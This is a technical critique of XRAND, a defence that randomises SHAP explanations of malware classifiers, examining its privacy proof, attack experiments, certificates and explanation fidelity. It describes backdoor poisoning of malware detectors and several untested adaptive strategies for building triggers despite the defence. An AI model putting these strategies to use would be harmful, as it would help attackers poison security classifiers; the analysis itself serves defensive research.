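pi = e^(ε/k) / (e^(ε/k) + τ)

Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy*, give the same formula for generalised randomised response, which extends the coin survey to questions with more than two answers. Here there are τ + 1 possible answers, one for keeping the feature and τ for swapping it. The following values are for k = 10 and τ = 50:

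| Total budget ε | Budget per feature | Chance that a top-10 feature keeps its place | Average number of the ten that do | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.2% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 20 | 2 | 13% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 75% | 7.5 | Less than 0.001% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 10.0 | Less than 0.001% |

A total budget of 10 still moves nearly all of the top ten features, because they share the budget and each has 51 possible outcomes. The attack experiments used budgets from 0.1 to 10. These must be totals, because the attack mostly failed, whereas a budget of 10 per feature would have left the ranking almost intact.

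The table shows the highest keep probabilities that the theorem allows. The smallest weight can't exceed the average weight of 1/τ, so uneven losses can only lower the keep probability. At ε = 10, giving just one possible partner a weight of 0.1% instead of 2% lowers the keep probability from 5.2% to 0.3%. The feature is therefore more likely to move if one of its possible swaps is very harmful, although it will usually swap with a different partner.

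At small budgets, the released top ten is worse for a naive attacker than a random choice. Ten features picked at random from the top 60 would include 1.7 of the true top ten on average, but XRAND's list at ε = 10 includes only 0.5, and it doesn't match random choice until ε reaches about 23. An attacker who knows about the defence can instead pick ten features at random from ranks 11 to 60. At ε = 10, these would include 1.9 of the true top ten on average, because about 9.5 of the true top ten are now in those ranks.

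This also makes redrawing the swaps more dangerous. Suppose the provider redraws them every week for a year at ε = 10, while the true ranking stays the same. Each of the true top ten would appear in the released top ten about three times, and each feature from ranks 11 to 60 would appear nine or ten times. The attacker could identify the most important features in the top 60 by how rarely they appear in the released top ten.

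### Step 2: adjusting each explanation

Step 1 produces a list of swaps in the aggregated explanation, but users receive explanations of individual files. For each query, the provider computes the exact SHAP values wx and looks for a small change φ that puts them in the required order. Nguyen and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ ((wx + φ)ᵀz − f(z))² · exp(−‖z − x‖² / σ²) + λ‖φ‖, with the sum over the neighbours z of x

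subject to

- w′a ≤ w′b for every pair (a, b) in Q, where w′ = wx + φ
- φa = 0 for every feature a that isn't in any of these pairs

The first term is again the explanation loss. The second penalises large changes, and λ sets how strongly. Q is a list of order constraints. When the features at ranks i and j swap, each must fall between the neighbours of its new rank. The problem is convex, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck in a worse local minimum. The user receives w′.

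The method works because adding inequalities preserves their direction. If the debug section is at least as goodware-oriented as the signature in every released explanation, it is also at least as goodware-oriented in the sum over any set of files, however many the attacker queries. This includes sums over only the files that share a certain value, which the greedy procedure uses to build a trigger.

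The three invented files from the beginning show this on a small scale. Suppose step 1 has swapped the signature with the debug section. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the provider ignores the explanation loss and the neighbouring ranks, and makes the smallest possible squared change. If the two values are in the wrong order, that change replaces both with their average.

| | Signature, exact | Debug section, exact | Signature, released | Debug section, released |
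|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | −2.0 | −0.3 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| File B | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.5 |
| File C | −1.2 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Sum | −2.6 | −1.2 | −1.35 | −2.45 |
| Sum of absolute values | 3.8 | 1.2 | 2.55 | 2.45 |

An attacker who adds up the released values now finds that the debug section is the most goodware-oriented feature, but the signature still ranks ahead of it by the sum of absolute values. XRAND constrains only signed values, so it doesn't control the ranking by absolute sums that Severi and colleagues used for their independent triggers.

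The released values also contain traces of the adjustment. In files A and C, the two features have exactly the same attribution, which would rarely happen by chance. The full problem produces ties too, because when a constraint rules out the solution that would otherwise be best, the best remaining one lies exactly at a constraint's limit. A tie therefore suggests that the provider has forced two features into order. The attacker can see from other files which of the two the provider has put ahead, and conclude that the other was originally stronger. The provider could require a small random gap instead of allowing ties, but this would change each explanation slightly more.

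The published constraints also need correcting, because they refer to each feature's neighbours in the original ranking. Suppose the third feature swaps with the 25th, and the fourth with the 40th. The feature that was 40th should now be fourth, but the constraints place it no higher than the original third feature. That feature is now 25th and must itself rank no higher than the feature in 24th place. The new fourth feature therefore can't rank above the 24th, except by a tie. At ε = 1, nearly all of the top ten move, so such conflicts would be routine. Using neighbours from the new ranking avoids them.

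Exact SHAP values also don't generally minimise this explanation loss, because it uses a distance weighting typical of LIME, whereas Lundberg and Lee derive SHAP values from a weighting based on how many features are known. The solver may therefore change some attributions even when they are already in the required order, although a large λ limits this. These changes don't have to cancel out, so the released attributions may no longer add up to the model's output.

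### Checking the privacy theorem

The theorem states that, for each top-k feature, no outcome of the randomisation is more than e^εi times as likely under one of two aggregated explanations, w and w̃, as under the other. To prove this, Nguyen and colleagues divide the largest possible probability of an outcome by the smallest. They take the keep probability as the largest and the probability of the least likely swap as the smallest. The limit on β then makes the ratio exactly e^εi.

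This is correct if all the swaps have the same loss. If they differ, a swap can be more likely than keeping the feature, and the proof divides the wrong number.

The invented example with weights of 90% and 10% is enough to break the bound. With a budget of 1 for the signature, the limit on β is 1 + ln(1) + ln(0.1), or about −1.3. Suppose that a second explanation has the same ranking but the opposite weights:

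| Outcome | Probability under w | Probability under w̃ |
|---|---|---|
| The signature keeps its place | 21% | 21% |
| It swaps with the debug section | 71% | 8% |
| It swaps with section entropy | 8% | 71% |

A swap with the debug section is nine times as likely under w as under w̃. A budget of 1 allows a ratio of at most e (about 2.7), so the actual budget in this example is ln 9 (about 2.2).

To avoid this failure, the largest weight must be no more than e^εi times the smallest, so the losses of a feature's possible swaps can differ by at most εi. With a total budget of 1 and k = 10, the largest permitted difference is 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues do not report these losses, so it is unclear whether their experiments met the condition.

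Even that condition isn't sufficient if the provider calculates β from its own losses, because β then depends on the explanation it is supposed to protect. Suppose that the weights are 50% each under w, where the signature is ranked first, and that β is again at its limit for a budget of 1. The signature then has a 58% probability of keeping its place. Under w̃, the signature is one of two possible partners for the top feature, with a weight of 10%, and has an 8% probability of reaching first place. The ratio of the two probabilities is 7.3, even though the signature is most likely to keep its place under w. The provider would need a single β low enough for every possible explanation, but the loss has no upper limit from which to calculate one.

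The exponential mechanism is a standard tool in differential privacy for favouring good options. *Permute-and-Flip* (2020) defines it as choosing option r with probability proportional to exp(ε·qr / 2Δ), where ε is the privacy budget and qr is the option's quality. Δ is the sensitivity, the most that any option's quality can change between the inputs the guarantee compares. XRAND's weights, exp(−ΔL), look similar but include neither the budget nor the sensitivity.

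A provider could repair step 1 by capping every loss at B, treating "keep" as an option with zero loss, and weighting all τ + 1 options by exp(−εi·ΔL / 2B). In the example with losses of 0.2 and 2.4, a cap of 2.4 would give probabilities of 39% for keeping, 37% for the debug section and 24% for entropy. Reversing the losses would change the probability of either swap by a factor of only 1.6, well below 2.7. However, the repair would make features move more often. With k = 10, τ = 50 and a total budget of 10, the keep probability would be at most 3.2%, compared with 5.2% before.

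### Rank positions or named features

The meaning of "outcome" in the theorem is unclear. It could be a movement between ranks, such as "the feature at rank 1 swaps with the one at rank 25". When the losses are equal, such movements have the same probabilities under every explanation. The theorem then holds trivially and doesn't show how well XRAND hides the features themselves.

An attacker cares about named features, such as whether the signature is in the top ten. The proof must therefore be about named features too when it compares a keep probability under one explanation with a swap probability under another. The signature can take first place by staying there under w and by moving up from rank 25 under w̃. But if w̃ ranks the signature at 61 or lower, it can never reach the top ten. Its probability of taking first place under w̃ is then zero, and no finite budget can bound the ratio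 of the two probabilities. The same problem arises if the signature is second under w̃, because the top ten never swap with one another.

Durfee and Rogers (2019), in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition*, faced a similar problem in counting popular items such as articles. Their algorithm considers only the items whose true counts are near the top, and one person's data can move an item into or out of that group. They explain that this makes pure differential privacy, the kind with no exceptions, impossible, so they accept a small probability δ that the guarantee fails and add a noisy threshold that makes borderline items unlikely to appear.

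Their solution doesn't carry over directly to XRAND. In their setting, one person can change each count by at most one, so only items close to the cut-off can enter or leave the group. XRAND uses local differential privacy, which has to hold for any two rankings, and any feature in the top 60 of one ranking can be far down in the other.

For named features, XRAND's guarantee can therefore cover only a narrow set of comparisons, mainly between rankings that differ because a top-k feature has swapped places with one of the next τ features. The swaps also never change which features are in the top k + τ. With k = 10 and τ = 50, an attacker who recovers the released ranking knows the true top 60 as a group (2.6% of EMBER's 2,351 features), however small the budget is.

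The guarantee would cover every possible ranking only if all 2,351 features had a chance at each place. With generalised randomised response over all of them, a top-10 feature would keep its place 6% of the time at a total budget of 50 and 90% of the time at 100, compared with 75% and 99.8% under XRAND. The features that moved up would also come from the whole ranking, so most would contribute very little to the model's predictions.

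The guarantee doesn't cover the explanations of individual files either. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024), which studies how attackers can reconstruct a user's private data from SHAP values, argues that differential privacy can't usefully protect these explanations because it would have to make those of any two files nearly indistinguishable, and users would then learn almost nothing from them. XRAND avoids this problem by applying the guarantee only to the aggregated ranking.

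Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless describe the explanation that the user receives as ε-locally differentially private. This would normally be justified by a rule that Arcolezi and colleagues give, that any calculation using only the output of a private procedure is equally private. But step 2 also uses the queried file's exact SHAP values and the model's predictions on its neighbours, and step 1 randomises neither. In the example, file B's attributions already satisfied the new order, so the user received the exact values. Even if the proof for step 1 were correct, the budget would limit only what the list of swaps reveals about the ranking.

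## How far randomisation stops the attack

A defence with a faulty privacy proof can still work in practice, because an attacker who receives the wrong feature ranking may build a poor trigger. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by running the greedy attack on explanations that XRAND had altered, and the attack mostly failed. But their attacker assumed the altered explanations were accurate, and attacks that don't need a feature ranking have succeeded far more often.

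### The experiments

The attacker queried the service with their own files, added up the altered explanations, and greedily chose the features most oriented toward goodware. Nguyen and colleagues let the attacker change any feature, but only to values found in the dataset.

On EMBER, they tried six values of the total budget, from 0.1 to 100, with τ fixed at 50. They also attacked a random forest trained on 10,000 PDF files with 135 features each, and a linear classifier trained on about 129,000 Android apps with 545,333 features. The table gives their results at a 1% poisoning rate. The LightGBM result without XRAND is their own, and the other three results without XRAND come from Severi and colleagues.

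| Data | Model | Trigger size | Total budget ε | Attack success rate with XRAND | Attack success rate without XRAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | LightGBM | 10 | 1 | 10.2% | 77.8% |
| Windows programs | EmberNN | 16 | 10 | 5.3% | 89% |
| PDF files | Random forest | 30 | 10 | 9.6% | 79% (at 1.5% poisoning) |
| Android apps | Linear classifier | 30 | 10 | 7% | 57% (at 2% poisoning) |

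The PDF and Android comparisons are rough, because the poisoning rates differ and Severi and colleagues let their attacker alter only certain features. Their Android attacker also computed SHAP values on a surrogate model, so a provider couldn't have stopped that attack by altering its own explanations. Nguyen and colleagues say they kept the same experimental settings. If those settings include the surrogate, they got the 7% by altering explanations that a real provider wouldn't control.

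The EmberNN result may have less to do with poisoning than it appears, since a greedy trigger of this size made even Tian and colleagues' clean network misclassify most malware. XRAND hides the most goodware-oriented features, so it probably makes the trigger worse at both poisoning a model and evading a clean one. Either effect would help the provider, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test their triggers on a clean model, so the effects can't be separated.

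Luck also matters, because the provider draws the swaps only once. With ten features and a budget of 20, all ten change places in a quarter of draws, but three or more keep their places in about one draw in eight. Nguyen and colleagues don't state how many draws their success rates average over.

### Why the protection fades above a budget of 20

The total budget ε is divided among the k features, and each feature has 50 possible partners. If all swaps have the same loss, a feature is as likely to stay as to move when ε = k · ln 50, which is about 39 for 10 features, 63 for 16 and 117 for 30.

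The altered top ten features include on average 1.3 of the true top ten at ε = 20, 7.5 at ε = 50 and almost all of them at ε = 100. In Severi and colleagues' experiments without any defence, the greedy trigger succeeded on 46% of malware against LightGBM with four features and 76% with eight, which suggests how useful these features are to an attacker. An attacker facing XRAND at ε = 50 therefore has nearly as many useful features as one facing no defence.

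Reducing the budget below ε = 10 brings little further benefit. Going from 10 to 1 lowers the average number of true top-ten features from 0.5 to 0.2. Nguyen and colleagues recommend budgets from 0.1 to 10, and all budgets in that range give almost the same randomisation for triggers of ten or more features.

The effect of a budget also depends on k. At ε = 100, a feature keeps its place 99.8% of the time if k is 10, but only 36% of the time if k is 30. The PDF and Android models therefore had more randomisation at ε = 10 than LightGBM would have had at the same budget.

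### Triggers longer than the provider expected

Nguyen and colleagues set k equal to the attacker's trigger size in every experiment. A real provider must choose k without knowing how many features the attacker will use, and too small a value leaves much of the ranking exposed.

Suppose the provider sets k = 10 and ε = 1, and the attacker takes the top 16 features of the altered ranking. The features originally ranked 11 to 16 can only swap with the top ten, so all six stay in the top 16. On average, about 1.2 of the original top ten move to ranks 11 to 16 and 0.2 keep their places, so the attacker gets about 7.4 of the true top 16. With k = 16, the attacker would get 0.3.

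With a 30-feature trigger and k still at 10, the attacker would get about 24 of the true top 30 features. Even an attacker who didn't know about the defence could do this by using a longer trigger than the provider had planned for. The provider can choose a large k to guard against long triggers, but the algorithm requires τ to be at least as large as k, so protecting 30 features means shuffling at least 60.

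Nguyen and colleagues' test of a 64-feature trigger on EmberNN with τ = 50 breaks this requirement. The 64 features had only 50 places to move to, so at least 14 must have stayed in the top 64 or shared a place with another feature. The paper doesn't explain how the algorithm handled this.

### What an attacker achieves without the ranking

An attacker who knows only which 60 features XRAND shuffles could build a trigger from ten of them chosen at random. Hiding the order of the features can't lower the attacker's success rate below that of this trigger, because a random choice doesn't use the order. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure that rate.

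In the LightGBM test at ε = 1, the altered top ten is close to a random draw from ranks 11 to 60, and the attack using it succeeded 10.2% of the time. A random draw from all 60 features would include 1.7 of the true top ten on average, so it might do somewhat better. If so, this rough comparison suggests that XRAND removes nearly all the benefit of the ranking for an attacker who trusts the altered version, and a smaller ε can't improve on that.

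The average success rate may understate the threat. In the 2023 botnet study by Severi and colleagues, random selection sometimes found useful features, and success rates tended to cluster at high and low values. An attacker with a surrogate model could draw many random triggers, test them on it, and use only the best.

Evidence from other tabular datasets suggests that the choice of feature matters most when the attacker can poison very little of the data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) tested each numerical feature as a single-feature trigger on several datasets, such as loan records and forest surveys. With 3% of the data poisoned, even the worst feature gave a success rate of about 100% in all but one case. At lower rates, success depended heavily on the feature, and some features needed at least 20 times as many poisoned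 samples as others.

Importance only partly explained these differences. In an artificial dataset whose features differed only in importance, the more important ones made better triggers. In most of the real datasets, the link between importance and trigger performance was inconsistent, and features with values concentrated in a narrow range tended to work better than those with evenly spread values. An attacker can look up a feature's distribution without access to any model explanation. However, Pleiter and colleagues used values outside the normal range for these tests, which XRAND's attacker is not allowed to do, and their datasets have far fewer features than EMBER.

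For malware, one of Severi and colleagues' results amounts to a test of an attack without explanations, though they didn't intend it as one. Their constrained attacker could alter only 17 features and put all 17 in the trigger, so the feature ranking made no difference. When the attacker used the rarest value of each feature (MinPopulation), the choice of values didn't depend on SHAP either. At 1% poisoning, this trigger succeeded on 41% of malware against LightGBM and 59% against EmberNN. Both figures are several times higher than those for the attacker who trusted XRAND's explanations, although the triggers differ in size and in how the attacker chose the values.

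Utomo and colleagues also used only features that an attacker could plausibly alter. Two of their ways of choosing values, picking rare ones and picking the 95th percentile of goodware, don't use attributions. With malware-like goodware, rare values succeeded on 98% of malware in EMBER's 2018 edition, and the 95th percentile succeeded on 94%. The method for finding such goodware compares distributions, so it doesn't seem to need attributions either. On EMBER2024's 64-bit files, rare values succeeded 16% of the time with random goodware and 99% with malware-like goodware.

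An isolation forest catches the rare values but misses most of the 95th-percentile ones, so a provider that combined XRAND with this filter would still be vulnerable to an attack that needs no explanations.

XRAND is therefore most useful against an attacker who can alter hundreds of features but wants to change only a few, because that attacker benefits from knowing which ones to choose. An attacker who can alter only 17 features may use them all.

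### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attacker knows that the provider uses XRAND and adjusts the attack to it. There seems to be no published attack of this kind, and no independent replication of the original experiments. The strategies below are therefore untested against XRAND, although some have worked against models without it.

The attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' threat model already has files to query, and could use them to train a surrogate model and compute attributions from that instead. XRAND does not affect a surrogate trained without its explanations. Severi and colleagues' surrogate attacks on LightGBM succeeded on at least about 82% of malware when the attacker could alter any feature.

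The attacker could also estimate attributions from the target's predictions, as Severi and colleagues did with Kernel SHAP. Nguyen and colleagues' service returns only a label and an explanation, which would make this harder, except that the explanation also reveals the score. Exact SHAP values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so the attacker can calculate how the score changes from one file to the next. XRAND moves importance from one feature to another, which may change the total a little but leaves it largely intact. The attacker could therefore work out scores from the altered explanations and use them to estimate the original attributions.

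With k = 10 and τ = 50, the swaps never move a feature into or out of the top 60. An attacker could therefore put all 60 in the trigger, and their order wouldn't matter. Severi and colleagues' greedy triggers succeeded on more than 99% of malware with 16 features against LightGBM and 98% with 64 against EmberNN. But the attacker would have to be able to alter all 60 features, which EMBER's hashed features make difficult.

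XRAND controls the order of signed attributions, but not the order of their absolute values. Severi and colleagues' best eight-feature trigger against LightGBM, which succeeded on 97% of malware, used features chosen by the sum of their absolute attributions. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the greedy attack, which uses signed sums.

XRAND often leaves equal attributions where it has forced two features into a new order, so an attacker could collect explanations of many files and count which pairs tie repeatedly. The attacker could then try reversing the order of those pairs. This might be harder in practice, because a swapped feature can also tie with its new neighbours, and an approximate solver may leave small gaps instead of exact ties.

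Defences against backdoors often look less effective once attackers adapt to them. Pleiter and colleagues found that spectral signatures worked best of the defences they tested, but an attacker who adapted to the method bypassed it in most cases.

In their September 2026 survey, Oksuz and colleagues list XRAND as evaluated only for backdoor guidance, meaning hiding features from an attacker building a trigger. They note that researchers often test altered explanations against an attacker who doesn't adapt, although a real one could combine many noisy explanations or switch to a surrogate model. XRAND's permanent swaps address the first tactic but not the second.

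### The certificate for training

Experiments cover only the attacks that someone has tried. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also offer two certificates meant to guarantee that no attack below a certain size can change a prediction.

The training certificate uses bagging, in which a provider trains many models on small random samples of the training data and takes a majority vote. If there are few poisoned files, most of the samples contain few or none of them, so they can't overturn a clear majority. Nguyen and colleagues take the exact limit from work by Jia, Cao and Gong. For an attacker who can only add files, the vote on a given file stays the same as long as the number of added files r satisfies

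r < n · ((1 + g)^(1/m) − 1)

Here n is the size of the training set, m is the number of files drawn for each model, and g is the winning label's lead in the vote. With 600,000 training files, 100 files per model and a vote of 95% to 5% (g = 0.9), the attacker would have to add more than 3,800 files to change the result. With 1,000 files per model, the threshold falls to about 385, because more of the models train on poisoned data.

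Nguyen and colleagues calculate this limit twice, once for the provider's vetted data and once after adding the crowdsourced files. They subtract the second limit from the first and call the difference the certified poisoning size of the crowdsourced data. They reason that if the limit drops by r, at least r of the crowdsourced files must be poisoned.

The drop in the limit when the crowdsourced files are added doesn't measure how many of them are poisoned. Each limit applies to files that someone might add later, and harmless but unusual files can also narrow the vote and lower the limit. The limit can even rise. It doubles if the crowdsourced files double the training set and leave the vote unchanged, whether or not some of the files are poisoned.

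The first limit is a valid guarantee without XRAND, because it covers every possible set of added files up to that number, including files designed with exact explanations. However, the provider would have to use the voting ensemble as its classifier and keep the number of poisoned files below the limit.

To test the certificate, Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 files with triggers built from XRAND's explanations. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test files that the model classifies correctly and whose limit exceeds a chosen attack size. Certified accuracy was higher at smaller privacy budgets. The bagging formula doesn't include the privacy budget, so this improvement must come from the weaker triggers in the training data, and a different attack could remove it.

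### The certificate for predictions

The second certificate applies to an already trained model and is meant to guarantee that a trigger below a certain size can't change its prediction. It uses PixelDP, which adds random noise to a model's input and averages the output over many draws. With enough noise, changing the input by a distance of up to μ can't change the expected score of either label by more than a factor of e^ε. This ε describes the noise in the classifier's input and is separate from the budget for the swaps.

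With two labels and noise that satisfies pure differential privacy (δ = 0), PixelDP certifies a prediction if the winning label's expected score is more than e^(2ε) times the other's. The winning label therefore needs an expected score of about 55% at ε = 0.1 and about 88% at ε = 1.

The necessary amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the most that the protected quantity can change when the input changes by one unit. Nguyen and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise to

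σ = Δ · μ / ε

For Δ, however, they use the average change that XRAND makes to an attribution:

Δ = (1 / (N · d)) · Σ |w′ − w|, summed over all d features of N files

Here w is the exact attribution and w′ is the altered one. An average can't replace a maximum in differential privacy, because the guarantee has to hold in the worst case. Suppose XRAND changes 20 of a file's 2,351 attributions by 0.5 each. The average change is about 0.004, less than a hundredth of the largest change, because the other 2,331 attributions stay the same.

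Taking the largest change instead wouldn't solve the problem, because Δ would still measure how much the provider altered an explanation. PixelDP requires a measure of how a change in the file affects the quantity that receives the noise. If the provider switched XRAND off, Δ would be zero, and the formula would certify triggers of any size without any noise.

Nguyen and colleagues defend their choice of sensitivity partly by noting that XRAND alters the explanations only once. Drawing the noise once stops an attacker from averaging it out, but it doesn't limit how much the model's output can change between two inputs, which the sensitivity has to measure.

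The paper reports certified accuracies of 89.17% and 90.42% for budgets between 0.1 and 1. These figures don't establish that the model resists triggers, because the paper used the wrong sensitivity to set the noise. It also doesn't state which trigger size μ the figures apply to. An alternative certificate, based on an ensemble of five models with noisy inputs, reached only 50%, the same as a model that always gives the same answer would score on a test set that is half malware.

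A provider could use PixelDP with the correct sensitivity, but covering realistic triggers would take a lot of noise. PixelDP certifies predictions against changes up to a given distance, and a backdoor trigger can change a few features by very large amounts. For example, one of Severi and colleagues' triggers sets the file size to about 1.2 million bytes. Any guarantee would also come entirely from the noise in the classifier's input, so it would still hold if the provider released exact explanations.

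## What randomisation does to the fidelity of explanations

A swap that misleads an attacker also misleads every honest user who reads the same explanation. Nguyen and colleagues report that XRAND's explanations stay faithful, but their main test is barely sensitive to the kind of change XRAND makes. What a user loses depends on how many reasons they read and whether they want to know why a file looks harmless or why it looks malicious.

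### Four measures

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that the exact and released explanations have in common.
- Rank correlation compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features and d is how many places each one has moved. Identical orders score 1 and opposite orders score −1.
- Squared error is Σ (w′ − w)², where w is a feature's exact attribution and w′ is the released one.
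- The log-odds test erases the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score moves. A bigger movement means that the explanation did better at finding what the model relies on.

The following invented file has six features. For simplicity, they don't interact, so erasing one changes the score by exactly its attribution. The provider swaps the attributions of the digital signature and the program icon.

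| Feature | Exact attribution | Released attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Version information | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Debug section | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Program icon | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| Timestamp | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Section entropy | +0.3 | +0.3 |

Here are the measures before and after the swap:

| Measure | Exact explanation | Released explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap with the exact explanation | 100% | 50% |
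| Rank correlation with the exact explanation | 1 | 0.49 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4.5 |
| Log-odds change, top two features erased | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Log-odds change, top four features erased | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Swapping the signature and the icon moves each by three places, so Σd² is 18 and the rank correlation is 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. Each value changes by 1.5, so the squared error is 2 × 1.5² = 4.5. If the test erases the top two features, under the exact explanation it erases the signature and the version information, which together account for 3.2. Under the released explanation it erases the icon and the version information, which account for only 1.7. If it erases the top four, it removes the same features under both explanations, so the swap doesn't affect the result.

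XRAND's second step changes the attributions less than a full exchange would. If we ignore the explanation loss, the smallest squared change that puts the first four features in their new order gives each of them an attribution of −1.15. The squared error is then 1.2, compared with 4.5 for a full exchange. But the user sees four equally important features, although the signature counts four times as much as the icon.

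### The evidence for XRAND

Nguyen and colleagues ran the log-odds test on 20,000 harmless and malicious files, erasing the top 20% of features each time. At ε = 1 and ε = 10, XRAND's explanations scored about as well as the exact SHAP values. The researchers attribute this to the small number of features that XRAND protects, ten in this case.

A plot of one test file's exact and released explanations shows minor differences in fewer than 10 of the 2,351 features. Plots of three more files look similar. The text doesn't give the privacy budget for any of these files.

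Finally, they prove that all the squared error comes from the first k + τ features of the aggregated ranking. The proof locates the error but doesn't bound its size. Their plot shows that the error grows with τ, because top features can then move further down, and shrinks as ε rises, because fewer of them move.

A provider can't gain much fidelity by adjusting ε within the recommended range, because nearly all of the top ten features move at any of those budgets. Larger budgets preserve more of the ranking, but they also reveal more of it to the attacker. Reducing τ has the same effect. If all swaps are equally likely, an average of about 2.1 of the ten protected features keep their places at ε = 10 when τ = 10, the smallest value the algorithm allows for ten features, compared with 0.5 when τ = 50.

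### Why the log-odds scores barely change

Erasing 20 per cent of the 2,351 features removes 470 of them, but the swaps stay within the top 60 of the aggregated ranking. If a file's own top 470 includes all 60, the test erases the same features before and after randomisation. The score would then be identical even if the provider shuffled all 60 at random.

Some of the 60 features that XRAND adjusts may rank much lower in a single file, so an adjustment can push a feature into or out of that file's top 470. XRAND leaves the other attributions unchanged, so at most about 60 of the 470 erased features, or 13%, can differ, and the true number is probably far smaller.

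A second problem is that, on malicious files, the test mostly erases features that XRAND does not shuffle. Nguyen and colleagues describe the erased features as those whose removal can change the predicted label, which for malware means the malware-oriented ones. XRAND shuffles the features that are most goodware-oriented overall.

The choice of measure can make the same randomisation look harmless or severe. Suppose that all of the top ten features move, each to a different place between 11 and 60, with every place equally likely. The aggregated ranking then changes as follows:

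| Comparison with the exact ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all 2,351 features | 0.99999 |
| Overlap of the top 470 | 100% |
| Rank correlation within the top 60 (average) | 0.38 |
| Overlap of the top 10 | 0% |

XRAND can leave the log-odds scores almost unchanged while only 5% of the top ten features keep their place. The plotted file is also consistent with this, since nine altered features would be 0.4% of the whole explanation but could be nine of the top ten.

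Top-10 overlap is the most relevant measure for a user who reads only ten reasons. It has to be calculated for each file, because a file's main reasons can differ from the model's. If a file's ten strongest goodware reasons are also the model's top ten, the user may lose nearly all of them. If only three are, XRAND may directly remove those three, and the features it promotes could displace others. Some files' reasons will already be in the required order and need no change. Nguyen and colleagues don't report top-10 overlap, so the actual loss is unknown.

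The difference between explaining a single file and explaining the whole model also gives the defence a chance of being useful. In the aggregated ranking, top-k overlap measures both the fidelity of the user's explanations and the attacker's knowledge, so one can't rise without the other. An honest user loses less than the attacker only if the features that matter most for their file differ from those that matter most for the model as a whole.

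### A more suitable test

Changing the cut-off from 470 features to ten would make the log-odds test more sensitive, but would leave another weakness. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that erasing features produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If the prediction changes, the erased features may have been important, or the model may simply be reacting to a strange input. (This is a different team from the one behind *Jigsaw Puzzle*.)

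A Windows program with 470 of its features erased is a very unusual input, and XRAND's paper doesn't specify what values replace the erased features. This matters on EMBER because unnatural combinations of values often stopped Severi and colleagues' clean neural network from recognising harmless files.

Researchers can avoid this by retraining the model on inputs with features erased, but they are then testing explanations of a different model. Yang and colleagues instead plant a backdoor, so that they know in advance which features cause a prediction. Their benchmark, BackX, works like this:

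1. Train an image classifier on poisoned data until the trigger reliably produces the chosen class.
2. Show it an image with the trigger, and compute attributions for that class.
3. Take the highest-ranked pixels and replace them with the same pixels from the original image.
4. Check whether the prediction returns to the true class, and what share of the trigger was among the selected pixels.

The share in the last step is called trigger recall. It requires no change to the inputs beyond the trigger, though Yang and colleagues concede that it is less sensitive than their other measures to small changes in attributions. The replacement pixels come from a real image, so the repaired input stays close to the training data.

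The BackX paper rates benchmarks on whether the model stays unchanged, the inputs stay realistic, the right answer is known and the measure reacts to changes in attributions. It gives BackX 3.5 points out of 4, and gives the methods that remove or alter inputs 2 to 2.5. The paper is scoring its own benchmark against its own criteria, but the objection to erasing features doesn't depend on these scores.

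BackX would need adapting to test XRAND, because it covers nine attribution methods on three image collections and leaves out SHAP, which Yang and colleagues consider computationally demanding and unreliable. For malware, a provider could train a separate test model with a ten-feature trigger, then count how many trigger features are among the ten that explanations rank highest as evidence of goodware when malware carries the trigger. If there were nine with exact SHAP values and one with XRAND's, randomisation would have hidden eight known causes of the prediction.

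The trigger would have to use features from the top 60 of the aggregated ranking. XRAND does not change the others, so a trigger outside the 60 could make the defence look almost harmless. A fair test would report results for triggers in the top ten, in ranks 11 to 60 and below 60.

Checking whether the original SHAP explanation was right requires a planted backdoor. Measuring the error that randomisation adds is much easier, because the provider has both the original and randomised explanations and can compare their first ten reasons for each file. The comparison should treat harmless and malicious files separately. An average alone could hide a minority of users who receive almost entirely wrong reasons.

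### Who bears the loss

A customer's security analyst who investigates missed malware needs to know which goodware-oriented features led the model to classify it as goodware, but XRAND shuffles these features. If the model has a backdoor, the trigger may be among them, and the analyst could spend time on a harmless icon while the real cause is 40 places down the list. The provider's own analysts can avoid this by using the exact values.

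Someone whose harmless program gets flagged wants to know which features pointed to malware. Most of the malware-oriented attributions they see are exact, since XRAND changes only features that point to goodware overall. But a feature that points to goodware overall can still point to malware in a particular file. Suppose that the provider has promoted the debug section above the signature, and that in this file the debug section scores +0.8 and the signature −0.4, where positive scores point to malware. The smallest change that puts them in the required order gives both +0.2. The debug section, which was the main reason for the verdict, loses three quarters of its score, and the signature appears to count against the program when it actually counted in its favour.

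Auditors lose the most, because to find out what a model relies on in general, they add up explanations of many cases, exactly as the attacker does. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model uses age, and age is one of ten features that XRAND protects. With τ = 50 and ε = 10, age would drop out of the released top ten about 95% of the time. Collecting more explanations wouldn't help, because the provider draws the swaps only once. The auditor therefore can't correct for the randomness the way the analyst of a coin survey can when many people toss the coin.

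A provider with something to hide could present randomised explanations as a security measure. The effect would be close to fairwashing, even if the randomisation algorithm ran exactly as published.

Randomisation would reduce the fidelity of explanations more for models with few features than for EMBER models. With 20 features and k = 10, τ must be at least 10, so the swaps cover the entire list. Hiring and credit models may well have about this many features, and their explanations often matter more to the people affected.

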